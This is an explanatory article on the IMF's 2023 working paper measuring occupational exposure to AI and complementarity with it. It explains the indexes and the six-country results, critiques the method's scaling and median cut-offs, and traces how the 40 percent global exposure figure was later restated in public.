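# The IMF working paper on labor market exposure to AI (Pizzinelli and others, 2023)

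## How the paper measures exposure and complementarity

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023) is a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty. The economists Carlo Pizzinelli, Augustus Panton, Marina M. Tavares, Mauro Cazzaniga and Longji Li wrote it to find out which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) affects and, among those, where it is more likely to support workers than to replace them. The IMF later used their method to estimate that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. The IMF publishes working papers as research in progress, and the views in them are the authors' own.

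Economists already had several indexes of "exposure", which is roughly how much AI's abilities overlap with what a job requires. Lawyers and telemarketers score similarly on such an index because both work mostly with language. Most builders of these indexes deliberately left open whether AI would help workers or replace them. Some researchers had tried to settle this task by task, counting an occupation as replaceable if AI could do most of its tasks. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that approach too narrow. Nobody can yet say which tasks AI will perform without supervision, and a society's willingness to let a machine act alone also depends on how serious a mistake would be and who would be responsible for it. So they kept an existing exposure index and built a second index, which they call complementarity, from the social and physical conditions of work.

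### The occupational data

Both indexes use data from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor started in 1998. It relies mostly on surveys to describe the abilities and training that nearly 1,000 occupations require and the conditions people work in.

O*NET covers only the United States. To use it for other countries, the IMF authors convert its codes to the US Standard Occupational Classification and then to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. ISCO-08 codes range from one digit, for broad groups such as managers or clerical support workers, to four digits, for more than 400 detailed occupations. When several US occupations share an ISCO-08 code, the authors take the simple average of their scores.

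This translation assumes that an occupation involves the same key tasks and abilities in every country. The authors argue that the classification already captures some of the differences, since a worker in a factory with hardly any machinery is classified as a manufacturing laborer rather than a machine operator. This is a fair answer for jobs that the codes separate by equipment, but it is less convincing for bookkeepers or teachers, whose codes stay the same whatever tools their office or school has.

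### Exposure: the AIOE

The paper measures exposure with the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) from *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), which links AI to jobs through human abilities. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) had already used this approach to study progress in AI between 2010 and 2015. The 2021 index is forward-looking.

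The exposure measure uses a list of 10 AI applications, which its three authors took from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit that tracked progress in AI. The applications are abstract strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and instrumental music recognition. The measure also uses O*NET's list of 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension and inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness.

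Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied the link between the two lists. From their survey answers Felten and colleagues computed a relatedness score between 0 and 1 for every pair of application and ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up an ability's 10 scores gives the exposure of that ability:

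$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{10} x_{kj}$$

Here $x_{kj}$ is the relatedness of application $k$ to ability $j$. An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5. All 10 applications have equal weight, so music recognition counts as much as language modeling.

The last step turns abilities into occupations. The AIOE of occupation $i$ is a weighted average of the exposures of the 52 abilities:

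$$\text{AIOE}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{ji} \, I_{ji}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{ji} \, I_{ji}}$$

The weights come from O*NET. $L_{ji}$ is the prevalence of ability $j$ in the occupation, on a scale up to 7, and $I_{ji}$ is its importance, on a scale up to 5. Felten and colleagues divide each by its maximum so that the two count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a prevalence of 4.88, which gives a weight of about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0.

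The denominator keeps an occupation from scoring high merely because it calls on many abilities. On the plain weighted sum, surgeons and physicists rank third and fourth of all occupations, both more than three standard deviations above the mean. After the division, physicists are still 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, but surgeons fall to 0.05 below it, because they also need steady hands, good eyesight and physical stamina, which are less related to the 10 applications.

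The exposure scores largely rank office work above physical work. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries are at the top of the 774 occupations, and dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers are at the bottom. A high score does not indicate whether AI will help or replace workers.

Gig workers may not be good judges of how AI relates to abilities such as inductive reasoning. In *Occupational Exposure to AI*, a set of slides for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Seamans (2024) compared the ratings of the full sample with those of raters who had a graduate degree, raters who worked in computing or engineering, and raters who met both criteria. The correlations range from 0.80 to 0.99 and are lowest for video games. This is somewhat reassuring, but the better-qualified raters are also part of the full sample, and raters who agree with each other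 may still be wrong about AI.

The ratings also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Felten and colleagues give no date for the survey in the body of their article, but an online catalogue entry, Empirical Economics of AI's *Felten et al. (2021)*, lists the data as covering 2018 to 2020. That fits the journal's dates, since it received the manuscript in April 2020 and accepted it in April 2021. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, responded to the new systems by recomputing the index with language modeling as the only application. The result correlates at 0.979 with the original, so the ranking hardly depends on which applications are included. But the new version reuses the old relatedness scores, so it cannot show how people would rate language models after using one.

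The index covers only what its makers call "narrow" AI, software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions from them. The IMF authors include generative AI, such as language models and image generators, in this category. They exclude "general" AI, by which they mean software that thinks and acts on its own, in combination with robots and other automation.

### Complementarity: θ

The second index, written θ (theta), is the paper's own contribution. O*NET rates every occupation on 57 "work contexts", physical and social conditions such as how often people work outdoors or how serious a mistake would be. The IMF authors picked the 11 that they thought most relevant to whether AI would replace people or work under their supervision. They added the "job zone", O*NET's grade from 1 to 5 for the education, training and experience a job requires. The 12 items form six components:

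| Component | O*NET items | Weight of each item in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | 1/12 |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes; responsibility for others' health and safety | 1/12 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical proximity to others | 1/12 |
| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom to make decisions; frequency of decisions | 1/18 |
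| Routine | Degree of automation (inverted); unstructured versus structured work | 1/12 |
| Skills | Job zone | 1/6 |

The paper gives an argument for each component. For communication, people may still want a human to plead before a jury or explain a diagnosis, even where software could produce the words, and AI might help by reducing the speaker's bias. For responsibility, AI can predict which hospital patients are at risk and monitor their vital signs, but the authors expect that a person will still have to make the ethical judgment and answer for it. Criticality concerns decisions that workers make often and freely, and where mistakes can have serious consequences, as in air traffic control and critical care nursing. The authors expect AI to supply data and suggestions for these decisions while a human makes them.

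The argument for including physical conditions is that AI could replace a firefighter or a construction worker only if it were built into advanced and expensive machinery. This is a good reason to think such workers are hard to replace, but a weaker reason to think that AI will make them more productive, which the term "complementarity" also implies.

For the routine component, the authors point to earlier waves of automation, which mostly replaced work that people could write down as a fixed set of steps. Software can easily do the work of a telephone agent who handles many similar inquiries by protocol. Fashion designers, by contrast, have the lowest score for automation and the highest for unstructured work. The skills component is about training, since occupations that already require years of it have more room to add the use of AI to the curriculum, and their members often keep taking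 courses during their careers. The authors concede that this applies mainly to future workers.

To compute θ, the authors start with work context scores, which range from 0 to 100. They subtract the automation score from 100, so that little automation counts as high complementarity. They multiply the job zone by 20, which gives values from 20 to 100. Then they average the items within each component, average the six components, and divide by 100, so that θ lies between 0 and 1.

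The authors call equal weights a "cautious stance", given how little is known about how AI will spread. But because skills has only one item, the job zone, that item counts twice as much as public speaking and three times as much as the consequence of errors. The job zone is also only an ordered grade, and multiplying it by 20 treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The authors acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they chose the 11 contexts using their own judgment, and they back the choice with robustness checks.

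### Combining the two

The complementarity-adjusted index, C-AIOE, scales exposure down for occupations with a high θ:

$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times \bigl(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})\bigr)$$

$\theta_{MIN}$ is the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, which belongs to hand cutters and trimmers. For them the bracket is 1, so their exposure is unchanged. An occupation with the median θ of 0.58 keeps 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 of its exposure. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who have the highest θ at 0.78, keep 0.53 of theirs. Unlike a high AIOE, which indicates only contact with AI, a high C-AIOE therefore indicates a greater risk of replacement.

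Lawyers and telemarketers, who have about the same AIOE, illustrate the purpose of the adjustment. In 2023 Felten and colleagues ranked telemarketers as the occupation most exposed to language models. They could imagine software giving the caller prompts tailored to the customer, or a bot making the call. The IMF authors think the bot is more likely. Telemarketers spend much of their time describing products and recording customers' details, and their θ is low. Lawyers have a θ above the median, so the formula reduces their exposure by more than 27 percent, and telemarketers' by less.

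The authors also give a version that multiplies $(\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})$ by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. When $w = 0$, the formula gives the plain AIOE. They suggest that $w$ could fall over time as societies get used to AI and engineers overcome technical obstacles. Much of what θ captures is reluctance and inconvenience, which may not last.

### The scale of AIOE

Unlike θ, AIOE has no fixed scale. Its scores can be left raw, standardized, or rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the order of occupations by AIOE. But because C-AIOE multiplies the two indexes, the choice of scale changes the order of occupations by C-AIOE, which the paper does not discuss.

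The multiplier ranges from 0.53 to 1, so if AIOE scores are all positive, the adjustment can move one occupation above a second only if the second's raw score is less than about 1.9 times the first's (1 divided by 0.53). Raw scores are close together because every occupation uses a blend of the same 52 abilities. In *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada*, Statistics Canada (2024) rebuilt both indexes from a newer edition of O*NET and got raw AIOE scores from about 5 to 7, with a median of 6. The top score is only 1.4 times the bottom one, so with the right θ any occupation can rank above any other after the adjustment.

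A job with the highest exposure and the highest θ would get 7 × 0.53 = 3.7, while a job with the lowest exposure and the lowest θ would get 5 × 1 = 5. The least exposed job would therefore count as the one at greater risk of replacement. Rescaling the exposure scores to run from 0 to 1 changes the results to 0.53 and 0, which reverses the order.

Less extreme cases also show that θ affects the score more than exposure does on the raw scale, but less on the 0 to 1 scale. On the raw scale, an occupation at the median of both indexes scores 6 × 0.73 = 4.4. If its exposure rose to 7, an increase in θ from 0.58 to 0.68 would cancel the effect. On the 0 to 1 scale, raising exposure from the middle to the top doubles the score, and no θ in the data is high enough to offset that.

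The scores that Felten and colleagues published would be worse still. They are standardized to a mean of 0, and about half are negative. For jobs with negative scores, more complementarity would mean more risk. A job at −1 with the highest θ would move up to −0.53, while a job at −1 with the lowest θ would stay at −1.

Pizzinelli and colleagues do not state which scale AIOE was on when they multiplied it to get C-AIOE, and the choice affects every result that ranks occupations by C-AIOE. Their formula for AIOE gives raw scores, but the notes to their charts of cumulative employment describe AIOE and C-AIOE as normalized to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling C-AIOE after the multiplication would not change the ranking, and they do not say whether they also rescaled AIOE beforehand. The notes to two appendix charts mention a "rescaled AIOE", but this too may apply only to the charts. The best clue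 is a breakdown of employment by type of work. In the half of occupations with the highest AIOE, 61 percent of workers have non-routine cognitive jobs and 3 percent have non-routine manual ones. In the top half by C-AIOE, the shares are 33 percent and 19 percent. θ must affect C-AIOE strongly to move so many manual jobs into the top half. This suggests that AIOE was on the raw scale or something near it, but the paper leaves the scale unclear.

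### The four groups

For much of their analysis, the authors take a simpler approach and split occupations at the median of AIOE and again at the median of θ. This avoids the problem of scale because the split depends only on the order of occupations on each index, which rescaling does not change. The table gives examples from the IMF paper and from Statistics Canada, which used its own medians.

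| | Low complementarity | High complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | Telemarketers, data entry clerks, economists, computer programmers | Lawyers, judges, family physicians, secondary school teachers |
| Low exposure | Dishwashers, dancers, welders, food servers | Surgeons, firefighters, plumbers, carpenters |

The authors focus mainly on the two high-exposure groups. They expect productivity gains where complementarity is high, if workers have the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Someone without those skills could still lose out, even in an occupation that does well as a whole. Where complementarity is low, the authors see a risk of a long fall in demand for labor, like the one that earlier automation brought to routine work. Complementarity matters less in the low-exposure half of occupations, because AI is less relevant to the work.

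"High" here means above the median occupation. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by construction, and the same half would be if AI were far weaker or far stronger, as long as the order of occupations stayed the same. A country's share of workers in high-exposure jobs can still be well above or below half, since some occupations employ many more people than others. The authors say the AIOE cannot be used to count how many workers are exposed, and they write that "attempting to provide an absolute quantification would not be prudent at this stage."

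Dividing occupations at the median also separates many that have similar scores. Surgeons, for example, are in the exact middle of the 2021 ranking, at 387th of 774 occupations. The IMF paper puts them in the low-exposure half, but a slight revision of O*NET's ratings could move them to the high-exposure half.

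## What the paper found in six countries, October 2023

On these measures, a country's exposure to AI depends on how many people work in each occupation. Pizzinelli and colleagues counted them using labor force and household surveys from two advanced economies, the United States and the United Kingdom, and four emerging markets, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. They chose each country's latest available survey outside the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, which was from 2022 for the UK, Brazil and Colombia, 2019 for the US and South Africa, and 2018–19 for India. *Gen-AI*, a January 2024 IMF note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues that reused these surveys, lists sample sizes from about 69,000 for South Africa to 2.2 million for the US.

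The authors limited the sample to employed people aged 16 to 64, including the self-employed and informal workers. They gave each person the US scores for their occupation, mapped to ISCO-08 codes. Five of the surveys record occupations at the four-digit level, which has 436 groups. India's survey uses the three-digit level, which has 130 groups, so the Indian results use scores averaged over broader occupation groups.

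The paper assigns each occupation the same AIOE and θ in all six countries, so differences between countries can only come from their mix of occupations. This leaves out differences in how people do the same job. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) finds that those differences explain much of the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries.

### Exposure by country

The authors ranked occupations by AIOE and added up employment from the bottom up. If every occupation employed the same number of people, 20 percent of workers would be above the 80th percentile. The actual share is 40 percent in the UK, almost 30 percent in the US, and under 15 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. About 25 percent of workers in the UK, 50 percent in Brazil and 70 percent in India are below the 40th percentile. The paper's text and chart notes differ on whether these cut-offs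 are percentiles of occupations or points on an AIOE scale from 0 to 1, but the order of the countries is the same either way.

The paper also reports employment in the four groups formed by the medians of AIOE and θ. It puts 51.9 percent of UK workers and 49.8 percent of US workers in high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs, but these two numbers cannot be right as written. Added to the 32 percent and 29.7 percent it reports in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, they would make 84 percent of UK workers and 80 percent of US workers highly exposed. Cazzaniga and colleagues give totals of "almost 70 and 60 percent" from the same surveys. The paper's own results by gender also rule out 80 percent for the US, since 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men there have high-exposure jobs.

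The numbers fit if 51.9 and 49.8 percent are shares of *exposed* workers. The UK's 32 percent would then be the other 48.1 percent of exposed workers, so the total would be 32 / 0.481 = 66.5 percent. The US total would be 29.7 / 0.502 = 59.2 percent. The table uses these corrected totals.

| Share of all workers, percent | High exposure | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity |
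|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 66.5 | 34.5 | 32 |
| US | 59.2 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Brazil, Colombia, South Africa | nearly 40 | about 20 | about 20 |
| India | 26 | 14 | 12 |

Managers and professionals account for most of the difference between the countries, because almost all of them have high-exposure jobs. Professionals make up nearly 30 percent of workers in the UK and just above 15 percent in the US, but less than 10 percent in India and South Africa. Managers are 14.4 percent of workers in the US and 10.7 percent in the UK, but less than 5 percent in Brazil. Emerging markets also have fewer clerical workers and many more people in low-exposure jobs such as cleaning and laboring, which ISCO-08 calls elementary occupations. In India, over 30 percent of workers are in agriculture.

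Managers and professionals also have the highest θ on average, so the complementarity adjustment lowers their scores the most. Under C-AIOE, the gap between the two advanced economies and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa almost closes, though the UK still ranks highest. India stays well below the others because farm work has little exposure even before the adjustment.

In the table, about 30 percent of workers in the UK and the US have high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, which are at greater risk of replacement, compared with about 20 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. The gap does not show up in C-AIOE because the adjustment also moves many manual jobs with modest exposure and a low θ up the ranking, and these jobs are common in emerging markets. The four groups do not depend on the scale of AIOE, so they are the better basis for the paper's conclusion that advanced economies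 face a more "polarized" effect, with more workers who might gain and more who might lose.

### Gender, education, age and earnings

Women are more exposed than men in five of the six countries. In Brazil, 52 percent of women and 32 percent of men work in high-exposure occupations. The authors attribute the gap to women's jobs in services and retail, which are more exposed than the manual jobs more common among men. India is the exception, with 24 percent of women and 28 percent of men in high-exposure occupations, because so many Indian women work in agriculture and elementary occupations.

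Women's higher exposure could help or hurt them. In all six countries, women are more likely than men to be professionals, whose average potential complementarity (θ) is second only to managers'. But in the UK, the US, Brazil and South Africa, they are also more likely to do clerical work, which has high exposure and low complementarity. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which calculates exposure from individual tasks, also finds women concentrated in occupations where AI is more likely to substitute for workers.

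Education makes a larger difference than gender. In most of the countries, about 90 percent of college graduates have high-exposure jobs, compared with less than 20 percent of people who did not finish high school. The UK is an exception, since 40 percent of people there who went no further than middle school have such jobs.

In the UK, 36 percent of graduates have high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, compared with 26 percent of workers with a middle school education or less. For high-exposure, high-complementarity jobs, the shares are over 50 percent and 17 percent. The authors conclude that the harm from AI may be more evenly distributed than the benefits. That holds across all workers in each group, but among workers in high-exposure jobs, the less educated are worse placed than graduates. About 60 percent of these less educated workers (26 of 43 percentage points) have low-complementarity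 jobs, compared with roughly 40 percent of the graduates.

The results for earnings are similar. Exposure rises with pay in all six countries, and in the UK almost everyone in the top tenth of earners has a high-exposure job. Cazzaniga and colleagues report that high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs make up about the same share of employment at every level of pay, though the share rises slightly with pay in emerging markets. They contrast this with earlier automation, which put middle earners most at risk. High-exposure, high-complementarity jobs are mostly at the top of the pay scale. This concentration is sharper in emerging markets than in the UK, where the share of these jobs is similar across the top four tenths of earners. These results concern the number of workers at risk, and the working paper does not estimate how much income they might lose.

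The six countries show no common pattern by age. The youngest workers tend to be less exposed than those in mid-career, but their high-exposure jobs are less often complementary to AI. The authors suspect that differing national trends in schooling and women's employment obscure any effect of age itself.

### How much depends on what goes into θ

To test their choice of items for θ, the authors left out each of the six components in turn and measured how the average of the other five correlates with AIOE.

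| Version of θ | Correlation with AIOE |
|---|---|
| All six components | 0.17 |
| Without skills | −0.21 |
| Without communication | 0.06 |
| Without routine | 0.13 |
| Without criticality | 0.20 |
| Without responsibility | 0.35 |
| Without physical conditions | 0.41 |

More exposed occupations are slightly more complementary when the index includes all six components, but slightly less complementary when it leaves out skills. Leaving out physical conditions instead more than doubles the full index's positive correlation with exposure. As a rough guide to the effect on the four groups, if the two indexes were jointly normal, 55 percent of high-exposure occupations would also have high complementarity under the full index, 43 percent without skills, and 64 percent without physical conditions. The real relationship is less regular, since complementarity tends to be highest at middling levels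 of exposure.

Pizzinelli and colleagues conclude that no single component drives the results. They note that if they removed skills, only professionals would move much in the ranking of broad occupation groups by θ, and all the other groups would stay in the same half. In slides from May 2024, however, Cazzaniga and colleagues write that skills "clearly plays a role" for managers, professionals and technicians.

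Professionals are an important exception, because they are the largest source of exposed jobs for graduates and account for much of the UK's high exposure. The paper also tests the effect of removing skills only for occupations. It does not recalculate the shares of workers in the six countries, so it does not show how many graduates or high earners would drop out of the high-complementarity group.

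The finding that graduates hold complementary jobs also follows partly from how the authors built θ. Its skills component is the job zone, and _Procedures for O*NET Job Zone Assignment_ (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes education as the "primary criterion" for assigning one. Under its guideline, an occupation that requires a high school diploma starts in zone 2, a bachelor's degree in zone 4, and more than a bachelor's degree in zone 5. Analysts then consider work experience, on-the-job training and similar occupations, and may change the zone.

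Each zone is worth 20 points out of 100 on one of six components, so moving from zone 2 to zone 4 adds 40 / 6 = 6.7 points, or 0.067 on θ's scale from 0 to 1. Moving to zone 5 adds 0.10. The range of θ, from hand cutters to oral surgeons, is only 0.47, so a graduate occupation would score noticeably higher than a non-graduate one even if all 11 work contexts were identical. Because graduates also tend to earn more, this scoring also contributes to the concentration of complementary jobs among high earners. The authors may be right that long training makes it easier to work with AI, but the surveys cannot confirm this because the assumption is built into the index.

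O*NET has since merged its two lowest job zones, according to O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones*, so anyone updating θ would also have to decide what value to assign to the merged zone.

The authors also ran a principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of variables that capture most of their variation. The best two combinations account for about 65 percent of the variation in the six components. The authors take the remaining third as evidence that θ covers several distinct aspects of work. But the components also overlap considerably, since two combinations would capture only about a third of the variation if the six were unrelated.

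Among the components of θ, skills correlate at 0.60 with communication and at 0.48 with the routine component, on which less routine work scores higher. Responsibility correlates at 0.51 with physical conditions and at 0.46 with criticality. Skills and physical conditions correlate at −0.35. θ is therefore roughly an average of two groups of components. Economists score well on training, communication and unstructured work, while pilots and surgeons stand out for responsibility, critical decisions and physical conditions. An occupation can reach the same θ either way, but the reasons AI would not replace the worker are quite different.

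Yu (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* with an index of working conditions that also uses O*NET's work contexts. Across 754 US occupations, those with a higher AIOE had less dull, dirty and dangerous work, but the association shrank after Yu adjusted for physical demands, job zones and wages. The "dull" score combined repetitive work with a lack of discretion. When Yu separated them, lack of discretion had the stronger negative association with exposure to language models, though Yu did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Averaging different working conditions can hide which of them matters, and θ averages a more varied set.

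### Other exposure indexes and formulas

The choice of AIOE as the exposure index also matters. Pizzinelli and colleagues compared it with several other indexes and found that it correlated positively with most of them, including one based on AI patents and one based on tasks that language models could speed up. The exception was an index by the economists Briggs and Kodnani, which correlated negatively. The IMF authors had to reconstruct that index from a written description, without the original data or code, which may explain the disagreement.

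Results by earnings can still differ despite a positive correlation. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate the same tasks with and without added context, such as news reports and descriptions of the workplace. They also produced versions with and without calibration to people's use of Anthropic's Claude. Adding context and calibrating to Claude use both shifted exposure toward better-paid occupations. The relationship between exposure and earnings in the IMF paper may therefore partly depend on how Felten and colleagues built AIOE.

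For the adjustment itself, the IMF authors tried two alternatives. One halves the effect of θ by setting the weight $w$ to 0.5. The other replaces the straight-line reduction with an exponential one:

$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})}$$

The table gives the fraction of its exposure that an occupation keeps under each formula.

| θ | Original formula | Half weight | Exponential |
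|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (lowest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58 (median) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.78 (highest) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

With the exponential formula, the gap between the advanced economies and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa again shrinks sharply, and India again stays behind. This is a weak test, because the two formulas give nearly the same fraction for an occupation with the median θ and differ by only 0.1 at the top. Halving the weight on θ has a larger effect, leaving substantial gaps between the advanced economies and most of the emerging markets, especially among the more exposed occupations. The gap therefore nearly disappears under C-AIOE only when θ counts in full.

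### What the authors leave out

The paper describes the jobs people held in a single year. It does not model how quickly employers will adopt AI, which depends on computing infrastructure and the cost of labor relative to capital. It also does not account for new tasks and occupations, which earlier technologies have created and which could give displaced workers other jobs.

The authors also treat each occupation separately, although changes in one can affect another. For example, if software lets a manager supervise more people, demand for the workers being supervised could rise even if AI does not affect their own tasks. Trade creates similar links between countries. If an employer moves clerical work to an AI system abroad, a clerical worker could lose a job to AI even in a country where hardly any firms use it.

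## How the method produced the 40 percent figure, January 2024 to October 2026

Three months after the working paper appeared, its five authors and three others extended the method from six countries to more than a hundred. Their note, *Gen-AI*, is the source of the IMF's statement that almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI. The IMF publishes staff discussion notes such as this one to encourage debate, and they do not necessarily represent its views.

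### From six countries to the world

Cazzaniga and colleagues kept AIOE, θ and the split at the median of each, but they needed employment figures for many more countries. They took these from the online database of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, which counts workers by occupation in a common classification. For each country they added up the share of workers in high-exposure occupations, and then they averaged the countries in each income group, giving more weight to those with more people of working age:

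$$S_G = \frac{\sum_{c \in G} P_c \, s_c}{\sum_{c \in G} P_c}$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of workers in country $c$ in high-exposure jobs, $P_c$ is the country's working-age population, and $G$ is a group of countries, such as the advanced economies or the whole sample.

The ILO data are much coarser than the surveys in the working paper because they sort workers only into the two-digit groups of ISCO-08. A footnote in the note gives the number of these groups as 72, but ISCO-08 has 43. The note's counts for the three-digit and four-digit levels, 130 and 436, are correct, so the 72 may be a slip, but it makes the world estimate look more detailed than it is. On average, each two-digit group combines about ten detailed occupations, some of which have little in common. Group 26, "legal, social and cultural professionals", includes lawyers, economists and dancers. The working paper puts each of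 these three occupations in a different category, but the two-digit data do not separate them.

The number of countries is also unclear. The note's text refers to 142, but the annex lists 125 for the chart that shows the 40 percent: 32 advanced economies, 56 emerging markets and 37 low-income countries. The 142 matches a different chart, which compares countries' readiness for AI with the size of their technology sectors. The annex also has a table of more than 170 economies, including China and India, but it doesn't mark which ones contributed to the 40 percent. Because the average is weighted by population, including or leaving out either country could change it noticeably.

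Because the average weights countries by working-age population, the result is not exactly a share of the world's jobs. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people of working age. In one, 80 million have jobs and 60 percent of those jobs are highly exposed. In the other, 50 million have jobs and 26 percent are highly exposed. The weighted average is 43 percent, but 61 million of the 130 million jobs, or 47 percent, are highly exposed. The real gap is probably smaller, since employment rates usually differ less than in this example.

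The table shows the results. The last two columns follow from the shares and ranges in the note.

| Percent of all workers | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure | Range across countries | Low-complementarity share of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 | 46 to 78 | 55 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 | 24 to 54 | 60 |
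| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 | 4 to 46 | 69 |

The world figure is close to the emerging-market figure because the other two groups roughly cancel out. Advanced economies are 20 points above 40 percent and low-income countries are 14 points below it. The average comes to 40 percent if low-income countries have about 1.4 times as many working-age people as advanced economies (20 divided by 14).

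Countries also vary a lot around these averages. The most exposed low-income country has about the same share of high-exposure jobs as the least exposed advanced economy.

Poorer countries have a smaller share of workers in high-exposure, low-complementarity jobs, but these jobs make up more of the exposed total (69 percent in low-income countries, compared with 55 percent in advanced economies). The note's summary says that "about half" of exposed jobs in advanced economies may suffer, which is a fair rounding of 55 percent. In their May 2024 slides, Cazzaniga and colleagues list the exposure of all three income groups and then say that AI may negatively affect half of these jobs, but the note's numbers imply more than two thirds for low-income countries.

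This pattern may partly come from the coarse data. The working paper used detailed occupation data for six countries, and in each the low-complementarity share is about half. India, the poorest of the six, has the lowest share, at 46 percent. None of the six is a low-income country, so these results cannot rule out a real increase among the poorest countries, but they show no sign of one between advanced economies and emerging markets.

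### What the 40 percent means

The 40 percent is the share of workers whose occupations are in the more exposed half of all occupations. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the share would be 50 percent in every country. As in the six-country study, differences between countries come from their mix of occupations, so the figure would rise if farm workers moved into office jobs. It would stay at 40 percent if AI became twice as capable in every occupation.

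Uneven progress in AI could change the ranking. If AI became far more useful in farming and construction, and these jobs moved into the top half, some office jobs would have to drop into the bottom half. The method would then count those office jobs as having low exposure, even though AI could do as much in them as before.

The median is also only one of several possible cut-offs, none of which marks a point at which AI starts to affect a job. Raising the cut-off to the 80th percentile lowers the UK's share in the working paper from about two thirds to 40 percent. In their analysis of UK incomes, Cazzaniga and colleagues count only jobs in the top 30 percent of AIOE scores, to allow comparison with earlier waves of automation.

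Pizzinelli and colleagues warned in October 2023 against using the AIOE to count exposed workers, but three months later they all co-wrote a note that made such a count. In that note, Cazzaniga and colleagues defend the grouping because it "highlights the overarching differences across occupations", although they acknowledge that both indexes and their cut-offs are relative.

This defense works for comparisons. If the ranking of occupations is roughly right, advanced economies have a larger share of their workers in the jobs where AI is most relevant, and the gap between 60 and 26 percent is informative. But the defense does not justify reading 40 percent as the share of jobs that AI will affect.

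The note's wording can be read as giving an absolute measure of exposure. The main text says that about 40 percent of workers worldwide "are in high-exposure occupations", which is accurate if the reader remembers that "high" means the upper half of a ranking of occupations. The summary shortens this to "almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI", which leaves out the comparison. The note also describes low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application", which a ranking cannot show. Surgeons, who are near the middle of the ranking, fall in the low-exposure half in the working paper, but the note gives them as an example of high exposure and high complementarity.

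### The figure in public use

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, presented the note on the day of its release, January 14, 2024, in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva 2024). She repeated that almost 40 percent of global employment is "exposed" to AI, but wrote that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies "may be impacted". She kept the distinction between the two kinds of exposed job, writing that roughly half might benefit, while in the other half AI might take over key tasks, which could reduce wages and hiring.

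She was less cautious in an interview with the news agency AFP, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported two days later. She said advanced economies and some emerging markets "are going to see 60 percent of their jobs impacted." The highest share for any emerging market in the note is 54 percent, so the note does not support her claim for that group. The change from "may be" to "are going to" also turns a measure of overlap between AI and human abilities into a forecast.

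After the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was "likely to impact" around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent globally, and still mentioned that about half of the exposed workers could benefit. A month later, Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, reported Georgieva as saying that AI would affect these shares of jobs "in the next few years". The note gives no such timeframe. It describes its results as most relevant to the short and medium term because they hold the mix of jobs fixed, but adds that the pace of adoption is hard to foresee.

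The strongest versions of the 40 percent claim came from the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, where Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" on October 12, 2026. A Reuters report in Geo News, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), paraphrased her as saying that AI could lead to 40 percent of jobs being "augmented, downgraded, or eliminated over time". The next day, Fore (2026) wrote in *Fortune*'s *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* that around 40 percent of jobs "will be" augmented, downgraded or eliminated.

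Both versions assign an outcome to every exposed job. In the note, exposure only means that AI is more relevant to an occupation than to most others. Some exposed jobs could stay much as they are, for example because employers find AI too expensive or unreliable. Both versions also leave out how many jobs fall under each outcome. A reader could take 40 percent as the share of jobs in danger, although the note puts only part of that group at greater risk and does not estimate how many jobs will disappear.

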